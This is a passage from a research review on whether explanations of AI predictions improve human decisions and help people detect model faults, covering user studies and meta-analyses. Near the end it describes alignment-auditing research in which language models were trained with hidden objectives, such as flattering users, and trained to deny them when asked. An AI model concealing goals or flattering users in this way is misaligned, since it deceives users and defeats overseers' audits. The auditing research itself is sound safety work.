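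A worked example shows why equal accuracy makes a better test. Suppose a loan officer and a model are each right about 80 of 100 applications, and that their mistakes are independent. They disagree about 32 applications, and each is right about half of those. She has some ability to tell good advice from bad, so when they disagree she accepts 12 of the model's 16 right answers and only 4 of its 16 wrong ones. The bank then adds explanations, which persuade her to accept two more answers of each kind:

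| | Applications | Correct without explanations | Correct with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right at first | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Only the model right | 16 | 12 | 14 |
| Only the officer right | 16 | 12 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 88 | 88 |

Together they reach 88 percent, which is complementary performance, but the explanations contribute nothing to it. She gains two correct decisions and loses two.

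In general, if acceptance rises by the same share $\delta$ for right and wrong advice, joint accuracy changes by

$$\delta \times (M - P),$$

where $M$ is the model's accuracy and $P$ is the person's. In the example, $\delta$ is 2/16, or 12.5 percent, and the two accuracies are equal, so the change is zero. If the model were right 90 percent of the time and the officer 50 percent, the same explanations would raise accuracy by 12.5 percent of 40 points, which is 5 points. An experimenter who tested only the second pair would report that explanations help. The formula assumes that people reach an answer of their own before they consider the advice, which they don't always do, but it is a useful guide to the experiments below.

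Bansal and colleagues note that a human and an AI can achieve complementary performance even when one is less accurate, if they make different mistakes. They chose partners of equal accuracy because this leaves the most room for explanations to help, and reasoned that explanations that failed under these conditions would be even less likely to help elsewhere.

### Beer, books and law-school questions

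Two of the tasks were to judge whether a review of a beer or a book was mainly positive or negative. The third was to answer multiple-choice logic questions from preparation material for the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test. The researchers first measured how well crowdworkers did alone, then selected items on which the model did about as well. The model was correct on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the logic questions. People in the preliminary tests scored 87 percent on beer reviews, 85 percent on book reviews and 67 percent on logic questions.

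Some participants worked alone. Others saw the model's recommendation with its confidence, such as 62.7 percent, and this was the baseline for judging explanations. The remaining groups saw an explanation as well:

| Condition | What the explanation covered |
|---|---|
| Explain-Top-1 | Only the answer the model recommended |
| Explain-Top-2 | The recommended answer and the runner-up |
| Adaptive | Only the recommended answer if the model was confident, otherwise both |

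For the reviews, the explanations were highlighted words selected with LIME, whose inventor, Ribeiro, co-authored the paper. Some participants instead saw phrases that a researcher had picked by hand, to test whether better explanations would help. No automatic method produced reasonable explanations for the logic questions, so a researcher wrote those, including plausible arguments for wrong answers.

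The researchers recruited 1,626 people and, after screening, analyzed data from about 100 per condition on each task. Each person judged 50 reviews or answered 20 logic questions, and learned after each one whether their answer was correct. On the review tasks, they earned five cents per correct answer, plus a bonus if their accuracy exceeded 90 percent, which they could not achieve just by copying the model's answers.

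On the beer reviews, people working alone averaged 82 percent accuracy, and the model scored 84 percent. People who saw the model's recommendation and confidence averaged 89 percent. Adding Explain-Top-1 gave 88 percent, which was not significantly different (p = .24). The recommendation and confidence also improved scores on the other tasks, by 2.2 percent for books and 20.1 percent for logic, relative to working alone. Explanations again brought no significant improvement, even with the hand-picked phrases or the adaptive design.

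The null results for the reviews are fairly precise. Guo and colleagues re-analyzed the data and estimated that each kind of explanation changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points, with margins of error of roughly one point, so even a five-point benefit would have been easy to detect.

Bansal and colleagues then separated the items the model got right from those it got wrong. Explain-Top-1 made people more accurate when the advice was right, but less accurate on beer and logic when it was wrong, which is overreliance. On books, however, people shown Explain-Top-1 did about 5 percent better on the model's mistakes than people shown only its confidence. The paper's summary, that explanations increased acceptance of the advice "regardless of its correctness", therefore fits two of the three tasks.

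The researchers suggest that the model's mistakes on books were mostly on reviews that people found easy, so participants soon noticed them and stopped trusting the model. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from very few mistakes. The model judged 84 percent of the reviews correctly, which left only eight mistakes in each set of 50, and it was wrong about seven of the 20 logic questions. A hundred people judging the same eight reviews can reliably show how people respond to those eight, but another eight might give a different result. The evidence that explanations did not raise overall accuracy is much stronger than the evidence for why.

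Participants' own accounts suggest that few used the explanations as the researchers had hoped. Two researchers classified 409 descriptions of how people had used the model. Among participants who had seen explanations, 42 percent mentioned using them, but only 17 people (about 5 percent) said they had used them to check the model's reasoning, while 29 said the highlights helped them skim the text. Faster reading could help someone with hundreds of reviews to read, but the study was not designed to measure it.

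When the model's confidence was low, the adaptive explanations also showed people the case for the other answer. As intended, people then agreed with the model less often. Their overall accuracy still did not improve significantly, because they had to solve these hard items themselves and also spot the occasional mistake the model made with high confidence.

### When the model knows more than the people

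The best-known positive result comes from Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, a study of fake hotel reviews that appeared at FAT* in 2019. Crowdworkers decided whether each of 20 reviews came from a real guest or from someone paid to invent it. People are very bad at this. A simple linear model was right 87 percent of the time, partly because it picked up on patterns such as the scarcity of spatial detail in invented reviews. There were 80 participants in each condition:

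| What people saw with the review | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The model's answer | 61.9% |
| The answer and two similar reviews, one real and one fake | 69.7% |
| The answer and a heatmap of important words | 72.5% |
| The answer and a statement that the model is 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| (The model alone) | 87.0% |

Showing people the heatmap raised their accuracy by more than ten points compared with showing only the model's answer. But simply telling them how accurate the model was helped at least as much, and no group came close to the score it would have achieved by accepting all of the model's answers.

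Lai and Tan also included a condition in which the highlighted words were random. People followed the model significantly more often when they saw these words, even though random words cannot show whether a review is fake. In Guo and colleagues' re-analysis, random heatmaps raised accuracy by 7 points and real ones by 10, so most of the benefit seems to have come from merely seeing something that looked like a reason. The 7-point gain is unsurprising given the formula above. With a gap of 36 points between model and person, a rise of one-fifth in acceptance of right and wrong advice alike would add about 7 points.

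People followed the model significantly more often with a real heatmap (78.7 percent of reviews) than with a random one (73.4 percent). In another condition, people who saw real highlights without the model's answer were slightly more accurate than people who had no help. One participant had noticed in the training examples that fake reviews used "my" and "I" a lot, and looked for these words afterward. So explanations can teach people something about a task they do badly, though the researchers suspect that the gain in accuracy depended on the training examples.

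Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, compared the same three levels of help on two other tasks. Each of 300 crowdworkers judged 50 cases, using either census records to predict whether a person had a high income or COMPAS data to predict whether a defendant would reoffend. A third had no AI help, a third saw the AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with a rule from Anchor.

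On the census task, where the model was right about 84 percent of the time, people did better with the prediction alone (p < .01) or with the prediction and an explanation (p < .001) than with no AI. The difference between the two forms of help was not significant (p = .28). Alufaisan and colleagues observe that an experiment without the prediction-only group would not have shown this.

On the COMPAS task, even the predictions did not significantly improve people's accuracy. People with no AI were right 63.7 percent of the time and the model about 69 percent, so always following the model would have gained them only about five points. Of the 200 people who had a model's help on either task, only 14 were more accurate than the model, and ten of those had seen no explanation.

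Unlike Bansal's group, Alufaisan and colleagues found no sign that explanations made people follow the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. They designed the experiment, with 50 people per group, to detect medium-sized effects, so it could have missed a small one. Still, the result is a reason to be careful with the claim that explanations generally cause overreliance. Explanations may persuade people only when they are easy to take in, like highlighted words, or when people have little else to base a decision on.

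### Confidence scores and trust

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), presented at FAT* 2020, reports an experiment on the narrower question of whether showing a model's confidence or an explanation helps calibrate people's trust. Trust is calibrated when people rely on a model more in cases where it is more likely to be right. The researchers argue that in Lai and Tan's study, people instead came to trust every answer more.

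Participants predicted from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000, then chose between their own answer and the model's. To give them some relevant knowledge, the researchers trained them on 20 cases and showed them how many people in ten with each characteristic, such as a particular occupation, had a high income. Participants were right 65 percent of the time on their own. The model was right 75 percent of the time, because the researchers had deliberately included many cases where its confidence was low.

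The first experiment had 72 participants and eight conditions. Some participants saw the model's confidence, stated as the number of times in ten it would be right about similar people. They switched to the model's answer more often when its confidence was above 80 percent. Participants who didn't see the model's confidence switched about equally often at every confidence level, so showing the scores did calibrate trust. In the second experiment, nine people saw a bar chart of SHAP values instead. Their switching did not vary with the model's confidence, and they switched significantly less than the people who had seen confidence scores.

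Nine people are too few to show that explanations have no effect on trust. The comparison with confidence scores is more informative, because their effect was large enough to detect in an equally small group.

Neither confidence scores nor explanations made the final decisions more accurate. Zhang and colleagues found that cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people, and that people were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence, so someone who correctly doubted the model's answer had no better answer to replace it with. In some conditions, they tried to change this by training the model without marital status, the most useful detail, and telling participants that they had information the model lacked, but this made no significant difference.

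This result shows that even when an explanation reveals that the advice is bad, it improves the decision only if the person can then make a better one. Experts may manage this more often than crowdworkers, especially when they have information the model doesn't have.

### What the combined studies show

Relatively few studies have tested whether explanations improve decisions made with AI advice. Rong and colleagues reviewed 97 papers with user studies and classified only about 20 as measuring how well people and an AI performed together. Most of the 97 measured trust, understanding or usability.

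Two meta-analyses, which statistically pool the results of many experiments, give a more reliable picture than any single study. Max Schemmer and colleagues published the first in 2022. They found that people who had a model's advice with explanations did better than people who had no AI, but no better than people who had the advice without explanations. Alufaisan and colleagues had found the same pattern on the census task.

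The second, by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, appeared in 2024 and covers 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It mainly compares people working with AI to whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the combination did worse by about a quarter of a standard deviation. It did worse when the AI alone outperformed the person, and better when the person alone outperformed the AI. Decision-making tasks tended to show losses, while tasks that involved creating something, such as writing, showed more favorable results.

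About half of the results that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled came from conditions with explanations. According to Guo and colleagues' summary, explanations did not significantly improve decisions. This comparison is weaker evidence than a randomized one because the experiments with and without explanations also differed in their tasks, models and participants. But it agrees with Schemmer's second comparison and with Bansal's experiments, which assigned explanations at random.

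Explanations could improve decisions in some settings and worsen them in others, even if their average effect is near zero. The meta-analyses cannot rule this out, and some of the individual experiments suggest it.

### X-rays and written explanations

Most of these participants were crowdworkers doing unfamiliar tasks. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) studied 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. This is the group most likely to use AI advice where radiologists are scarce.

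Each participant judged 80 X-rays in blocks of 20. For each X-ray, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and was right 70 percent of the time. It gave no explanation in one block, and in the others it gave a saliency map, a written explanation in the style of a radiology report, or both. Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was medically correct. An explanation can be correct even when the suggestion is wrong, for example if it accurately describes a shadow that has another cause.

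Across all cases, participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between the four versions. Kayser and colleagues did find differences when the AI's suggestion was wrong. In those cases, participants were 7.3 points less accurate with written explanations alone than with written explanations and a map, and 6.2 points less accurate than with a map alone. When the suggestion was wrong but its explanation was mostly correct, participants who saw written explanations were about 10 points more likely to agree with the AI than those who saw no explanation.

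The positive result came from showing text and maps together. Participants were 6.3 points more accurate with both than with no explanation when right suggestions came with good explanations and wrong ones with poor explanations. When explanation quality didn't match whether the suggestion was right, the combination seemed to reduce accuracy by about 4 points, though the drop fell just short of significance. A hospital could therefore benefit from such explanations only if they tend to be worse when the AI is wrong. Doctors can't select the matching cases themselves, because they would need to know which suggestions were right.

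Participants nevertheless ranked the AI with written explanations highest on average. They thought the AI with saliency maps was 17 percent less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate by design. Explanations also slowed participants down, from an average of 36 seconds per X-ray with none to 43 seconds with both kinds.

Large language models now give written explanations with almost any answer. In a 2025 paper, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Sunnie Kim, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, Vera Liao and two co-authors tested the effect of these explanations on 308 people who answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, as they had on two of Bansal's tasks. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources, which they could check, or when its explanation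 contradicted itself, which gave them a reason to look further.

### Getting people to check

One response to these findings is to change how people receive advice rather than what the explanation contains. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and two colleagues tested "cognitive forcing", or designing the interface so that people have to think before they accept an answer. One version made people decide before they saw the AI's advice, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only on request. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing an explanation.

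Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, which would make them hard to sell. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't. Having people answer before they see the model's answer is not enough by itself to produce complementary performance. Zhang's participants always did this, and their final decisions were still no better than the model's alone.

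In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain, and that checking many explanations is no easier than doing the task. For example, a crowdworker who has to read a whole beer review to evaluate the words highlighted as an explanation could just as well judge the review without help.

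In five studies with 731 people, participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The researchers varied how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much a correct answer paid, and all three affected overreliance on the AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve but the AI's route was easy to check, which is some of the best evidence that explanations can help in the way researchers had hoped. But people can check a route through a maze by tracing it, and they have no such way to check a prediction that an applicant will repay a loan.

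Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who had both worked on Bansal's study, turned this point into a general theory in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that an explanation helps a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Even a faithful account of how the model reached its answer usually doesn't do that. For example, knowing that a model gave a large weight to a defendant's age doesn't let a judge verify that the defendant will offend again. Because most decision tasks don't allow easy verification, Fok and Weld expect explanations to produce complementary performance only rarely.

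Guo and colleagues argue that an explanation doesn't always have to let people verify the model's answer. They think explanations help people use information they would otherwise miss, and an explanation can do this without revealing the right answer. For example, a sign that the model is unreliable may prompt a doctor to rely on her own examination of the patient, even though it doesn't verify the model's answer. Zhang's confidence scores worked somewhat like this, since they changed which answers people accepted without giving any evidence about the person each answer was about.

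Guo and colleagues seem right that Fok and Weld's condition is too strict as stated, but it holds up better as an explanation of past failures. Highlighted words neither verify the answer nor reliably indicate when to doubt it, so they fail under both Fok and Weld's account and that of Guo and colleagues.

Instead of looking for one property that makes explanations useful, Guo and colleagues propose estimating how much room a task leaves for improvement beyond what people can already do:

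$$\Delta_{\text{compl}} = R_X - R_{A^H}$$

Here $R_X$ is again the average payoff of an ideal decision-maker who sees all the details of each case. $R_{A^H}$ is the average payoff of one who sees only the decisions people made without an explanation, and who knows how often such decisions are right. If the difference is small, people's decisions already contain nearly all the useful information, and no explanation can add much. Researchers can also calculate how much the difference would shrink if the second decision-maker also saw the explanation.

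By this last measure, almost none of the explanations in Bansal's review tasks, apart from Explain-Top-1 on books, offered anything that people's decisions did not already contain. In the hotel-review task, where people did little better than chance, heatmaps and similar reviews closed between a quarter and two-fifths of the gap. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted the failure on beer and books. But they did the calculation years after the results were known, so it does not yet count as a successful prediction. A simple test would be to measure how well people decide without explanations, choose the explanations that should add most, and then check whether they do.

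## Whether explanations help people find faults in a model

The people in the decision experiments judged one case at a time. Before the bank uses a model, somebody also has to check whether the model has learned something it shouldn't have. This is the use of explanations closest to auditing, and few researchers have tested it on people. Of the 97 papers with user studies that Rong and colleagues classified, 15 measured whether people could detect undesired behavior in a model.

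The laypeople accepted an inflated price for a three-bathroom apartment, but finding faults is usually a job for technical staff. In the main studies, technical users also missed many faults, and explanations worked best when the user already suspected a particular fault.

### Data scientists and planted problems

For the CHI paper *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about what goes wrong in their work. They drew six problems from the answers and built them into census records from 1994, which a model used to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Eleven other data scientists at the company then explored the data and the model, each using one of two tools assigned at random.

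Five used SHAP to explain a model made of many decision trees. The other six used a generalized additive model (GAM), a readable model that adds up one curve per feature:

$$\text{score} = f_1(\text{age}) + f_2(\text{education}) + f_3(\text{hours worked}) + \dots$$

Each curve in a generalized additive model (GAM) can bend freely, so the model can be as accurate as many black boxes, but a simple chart shows everything it does with age. Rich Caruana, one of the researchers, had already published work on readable models for predicting pneumonia risk. The experiment tests whether data scientists, rather than doctors, notice a strange rule when a chart shows it to them.

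For example, the researchers imitated badly handled missing data by replacing the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age. The model learned to associate age 38 with unusually high earnings, and the age chart had a spike at 38.

| Planted problem | What the researchers asked about | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing ages filled in with the average | Age and income | 4 of 11 |
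| One type of employer listed under three names | Employer and income | 1 of 11 |
| Education recorded as two features | Each education feature and income | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours sorted into arbitrary groups | Hours and income | 3 of 11 |
| Data from 1994 | Whether the model would work well today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases to diagnose errors | How to improve the model, given 20 mistakes | 8 of 11 |

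Participants found about 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though Kaur and colleagues gave credit for any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more tests. The wording of the question about 1994 data also nearly suggests the answer. Participants had to notice the first four problems in the charts, and they did so in 11 of 44 cases, even though each question named the right feature.

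Participants were still confident, rating their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One GAM user saw the spike at 38 and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". A SHAP user compared average incomes, found that they matched the chart and concluded that nothing was wrong. In both cases the chart described the model correctly, but the participant mistook a fact about the model for a fact about people's incomes. Some participants trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available, while two others gave up on them because the charts explained less than they had hoped.

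Nobody in this study worked without a tool, so it can't show whether the charts helped. In the follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, about half saw normal charts, and the rest saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. People who saw the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they did not voice suspicions significantly more often or rate the model as less ready for deployment. Across all groups, about two-thirds gave it a favorable deployment rating.

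Many participants could not read the charts. When Kaur and colleagues asked what the axes meant, only 5.6 percent accurately described the score axis on the chart for a single prediction, and 1.9 percent did so for the other two kinds of chart. About half misunderstood the scores completely, often taking them for the model's predictions. GAM users did better than SHAP users on multiple-choice questions about the charts and found the work less demanding.

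People with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. The paper says experience was "strongly" related to lower confidence in the explanations and the model, but the correlations were only −0.17 and −0.27. A participant with two months' experience worried about the spike in the age chart, while one with four years' experience saw no red flags in rearranged charts.

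### Which methods respond to which bugs

Nearly all the faults in that study were in the data. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) sorted bugs by whether they enter through the training data, the model, or the inputs at test time. They then tested about 15 feature-attribution methods on examples of each.

| Where the bug is | Example | What the saliency maps showed |
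|---|---|---|
| Training data | The background gives away the label | Most maps highlighted the background |
| Training data | A tenth of the labels are wrong | Maps for mislabeled images looked normal |
| Model | Random numbers replace some of the trained weights | One family of maps hardly changed |
| Test time | The image is of a kind the model never trained on | Maps often looked normal |

For the first test, the researchers put every bird in front of a blue sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network trained on these pictures gave 97 percent of empty backgrounds the matching label, "bird" or "dog", which confirmed that it had learned to rely on the background. The researchers then compared each method's map with an ideal map that marks only the background, using a measure of visual similarity on which identical images score 1 and unrelated images score close to 0. Thirteen methods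 scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.1. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a more lenient target based partly on the method's own map of the empty background.

The maps were much less useful for finding wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained one model with an image labeled correctly and another with the same image mislabeled, and the similarity between the two models' maps ranged from 0.73 to 0.99.

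The third test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting from the layer nearest the output. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and several related methods stayed almost the same even after the upper layers had been fully randomized. Such maps can't be a good description of how the network reached its decision.

The accompanying user study had 54 participants from a university mailing list, more than 80 percent of whom reported some experience with machine learning. They acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. For each model, they saw photographs of dogs, the model's breed predictions and saliency maps, then rated how ready the model was to sell on a scale from 1 to 5.

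Participants firmly rejected a model trained on random labels, one with a scrambled top layer, and one facing breeds it had never seen. They mostly gave wrong labels as their reason, and anyone who can recognize a beagle could have done the same without a map. The model that had learned to recognize backgrounds is a better test of the maps, because its labels could be right for the wrong reason. These are the average ratings:

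| Type of map | Normal model | Model that relied on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

With the first two kinds of map, people rated the faulty model at least 1.5 points lower than the normal one, and most said the map had not highlighted what they expected. That is a better result than the paper's abstract suggests with its claim that people "fail to identify defective models using attributions". With Integrated Gradients, however, people rated the faulty model slightly higher than the normal one.

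Even in the favorable cases, it is unclear how much the maps helped. The faulty model's photographs had replaced backgrounds, such as a Newfoundland among sand dunes, which might have made people suspicious even without the maps. The researchers compared three kinds of map with one another and describe no group that worked without maps. They also note that people may depend more on explanations when the subject is less familiar to them than dogs are.

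### A hospital tag on an X-ray

Both studies left open whether explanations would reveal a fault that nobody had thought of. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) addressed this question.

One of their models estimated a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand. To plant a fault, the researchers pasted a hospital's tag onto every training image from the "pre-puberty" group and trained the model as usual. The tag is a spurious signal, meaning it predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with bone age. They also planted stripes and a blurred background, and repeated the work with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

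They then checked that the model had taken the bait by computing a spurious score:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x + s) = c \;\big|\; f(x) \neq c\big)$$

Here $x$ is a clean image, $s$ is the signal, $c$ is the group that carried the signal in training, and $f$ is the model. If the model puts 100 clean images in other groups and adding the tag moves 90 of them to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. The researchers called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and group.

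With a faulty model and a normal one to compare, they could ask what the maps would reveal in different situations. The table gives the similarity scores for the hand X-rays across four attribution methods:

| Measure | Maps compared | Good result | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Faulty model's map of an image with the signal, and an ideal map marking only the signal | High | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
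| Cause for concern | Faulty and normal models' maps of clean images | Low | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False alarm | Faulty and normal models' maps of images with the signal | Low | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

Someone who suspects the tag and examines a tagged image will probably see the tag highlighted. But the maps failed to mark the blur even when the researchers knew it was there. The false-alarm scores show that maps of a normal model also tended to highlight the tag, although the model ignored it, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence of a fault.

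The second measure represents the situation of an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at clean images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that she would not notice the fault from the maps. This is less clear-cut by their own guide to the scores, in which 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity. Three of the four methods fell in that range for the tag, so their maps did look different when the model was faulty. But the engineer has no normal copy of the model to compare with, and she could not tell from a different-looking map that a tag was the cause.

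The researchers also tested two methods that don't produce saliency maps. TCAV uses a network's internal activations to measure how strongly an output depends on a concept, which the user defines by supplying example images. When the researchers tested for each fault, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist or particular finger joints, the faulty and normal models looked alike. The other method ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. It could expose the tag only if the user started from a tagged image.

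In the user study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model. About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and 52 had no familiarity with the subject. Some learned in advance about possible spurious signals. These are the median ratings, where 5 means "definitely":

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
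|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who received no warning, those who saw explanations gave the faulty model a 3, and those who saw none gave it a 4. The explanations helped a little, but a 3 is neutral and would not stop a release. People who saw influential training images also gave the normal model a 3, which suggests they were more cautious in general rather than detecting the fault. Only the group that had both a warning and TCAV gave a median rating that amounted to a rejection.

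### Confirming a fault and discovering one

An engineer who suspects a fault can check for it by collecting images that contain the tag and explaining the output she thinks it triggers. If she doesn't already suspect the fault, she has to come across the right image, notice what the explanation highlights and realize that it shouldn't affect the output. Adebayo and colleagues think this difference explains much of the conflict in earlier research, because explanations had often exposed faults that researchers already knew or suspected.

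Their results support the distinction but also weaken the case for using explanations to confirm a fault. Once the engineer suspects the tag, she can paste it onto clean images and see whether the outputs change, which is how the researchers computed the spurious score. This test measures the fault directly and avoids the false alarms in the maps. Explanations may be more useful when the suspected signal is difficult to add or remove, because the test is then harder to run.

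Ribeiro's wolf experiment shows that explanations can sometimes help people discover a fault. Nearly all the students mentioned the snow after seeing the explanations, although the small number of pictures and the visible cue made this easier. The cause-for-concern measure covers a much harder case, in which the signal never appears. In practice, an engineer looking at a random sample of the training images for the "pre-puberty" group would see the tag at once, because it was on all of them.

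People may still miss a fault when the evidence is in front of them, however. Only 4 of Kaur's 11 participants questioned the spike in the age chart they were shown. When Valerie Chen and her co-authors asked people directly whether a similar error was present, most of those who saw SHAP explanations answered correctly. The tasks differed in other ways, but the results are consistent with people finding it easier to confirm an error than to discover one.

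Explanations have also revealed bias in real cases. Adebayo and colleagues cite several, including a study by Alex DeGrave and others of models that were supposed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays but relied on shortcuts. Such cases show that skilled researchers can use explanations to expose a fault, but not how often they would miss one, which is why experiments with planted faults are useful.

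*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), another reply, suggests in its subtitle that some post-hoc explanations "may be effective" for detecting unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a score for comparing any type of explanation in that setting. Detection requires a measurable difference between explanations, but a person still has to notice the difference and work out what it means.

The same caution applies to *ViG-Bias* (2024), which describes a test on hair-color classifiers. Where a classifier relied on a spurious feature, its saliency maps overlapped significantly more with the face and less with the hair. The researchers knew about the spurious feature beforehand and measured the overlap by computer. They then used the maps to improve automated methods of discovering bias, so a person doesn't have to interpret every map.

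Uninformative explanations can also do harm. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which people predicted a classifier's outputs less accurately with uninformative explanations than with none. An auditor therefore takes a risk by using a method without knowing whether it works on the model being audited.

### Newer tools and automated auditors

Some recent tools describe the suspected fault in words, so that the user doesn't have to interpret a map. *DEXTER* (2025) presents one that generates pictures and written descriptions of what an image classifier responds to. In its user study, 100 crowdworkers judged how well the pictures matched the parts of an image the classifier attended to, and DEXTER did better than an earlier tool, DiffExplainer. This result doesn't show that DEXTER helps people find more faults.

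Other researchers automate the search for faults. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) presents an AI agent that lists possible biases in a classifier, runs experiments and revises the list. The agent may report a bias, such as a dog classifier's preference for white dogs, only after several experiments have supported it.

Large language models need a different kind of test because some of their faults appear only in certain conversations. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams investigate it without being told what the objective was. The teams could analyze the training data and use sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that break a model's internal activations into parts that are easier to interpret. This tests whether people can discover faults more realistically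 than a saliency-map study does, because the investigators choose what to examine. But when a team finds the objective using several tools, it is hard to tell how much each one contributed.

According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an automated agent later took on the same challenge and uncovered the hidden goal using chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. In one example, the agent used interpretability to guess that a model recommended bottled water too often, then tested the guess and confirmed it. Here, looking at a model's internals mainly helps the auditor form suspicions, which can then be tested on the model's behavior.

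*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared such tools more systematically. The researchers built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and trained the models not to admit to the behavior when asked. An automated investigator then audited the models with different sets of tools, and the researchers compared how often it succeeded with each set.

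The most effective tools used other AI models to write many different prompts for the model under investigation. They searched for faults in the model's behavior without examining its internals. Some tools that performed well on their own helped the investigator less than expected. Similarly, in the human studies, users sometimes did not benefit from an explanation even when it contained the right information.

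Sheshadri and colleagues also found that success varied greatly with how they had planted the behavior. Models that learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations, and stronger training against confessing made models harder to audit. A success rate on planted faults is therefore a poor estimate of how often an auditor would find a fault that arose by accident.

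## Whether image explanations and feature visualizations help people

The saliency maps in the fault-finding studies come from computer vision. Researchers there had usually supported a new explanation method with computed scores or a few well-chosen pictures, but from 2020 several groups tested such explanations on people. The maps helped with some tasks and not others, and people often responded to a meaningless map much as they did to a good one. A group in Tübingen, Germany, also tested pictures that explain a model's internals by showing what individual parts of the network respond to.

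### Guessing ages with good and bad maps

*Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) reports a randomized trial in which 1,058 crowdworkers guessed people's ages from photographs of their faces. People and models both do this fairly well but often disagree, so an explanation could help.

Some participants saw only the photograph, and others also saw a model's guess of the person's age. Three more groups saw the guess with a saliency map, and each group saw a different kind. The good map came from the model that made the guess, and mostly highlighted the eyes and lines on the face. The faulty map came from a second model, which the researchers had trained on photographs with brighter backgrounds for older people, and it often highlighted the background. The random map put colored blobs near the edge of the picture, regardless of who was in it. The guesses always came from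 the good model, so these three groups differed only in the map they saw.

| What people saw with the photograph | Average error in years | Rating of the map (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 | n/a |
| The model's guess | 8.4 | n/a |
| The guess and a good map | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| The guess and a faulty map | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| The guess and a random map | 8.7 | 4.71 |
| (The model alone) | 8.5 | n/a |

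Seeing the model's guess helped people, but none of the maps significantly changed their accuracy or how close their answers were to the guess. Introducing the model as a fallible teammate named Pat led to the same average error as showing the good map.

The usual argument for saliency maps assumes that people react to their quality. People should trust an age prediction when the map highlights wrinkles and become suspicious when it highlights the wall behind the face. If they follow the model equally in both cases, the map can't keep them from relying on a model that has learned the wrong thing. One participant noticed that the random maps missed the face, but wrote that "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it".

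Trusting the model's guesses was sensible, since the model was good and anyone who distrusted it because of the map would probably have done worse. The accuracy figures alone therefore don't show that people ignored a useful warning. Better evidence is that faulty and random maps did not significantly reduce people's trust even on photographs where the model's guess was far off. However, the trust estimates are imprecise. Chu and colleagues could not rule out that random maps moved people's answers up to 1.5 years further from the model's, which would be a sizable effect.

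### Believing wrong predictions

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared four explanation methods in 19 studies with 50 crowdworkers each. All four methods explained a model that identifies bird species, a task few laypeople can do. Participants never saw the names of the species, so they had to rely on the explanations.

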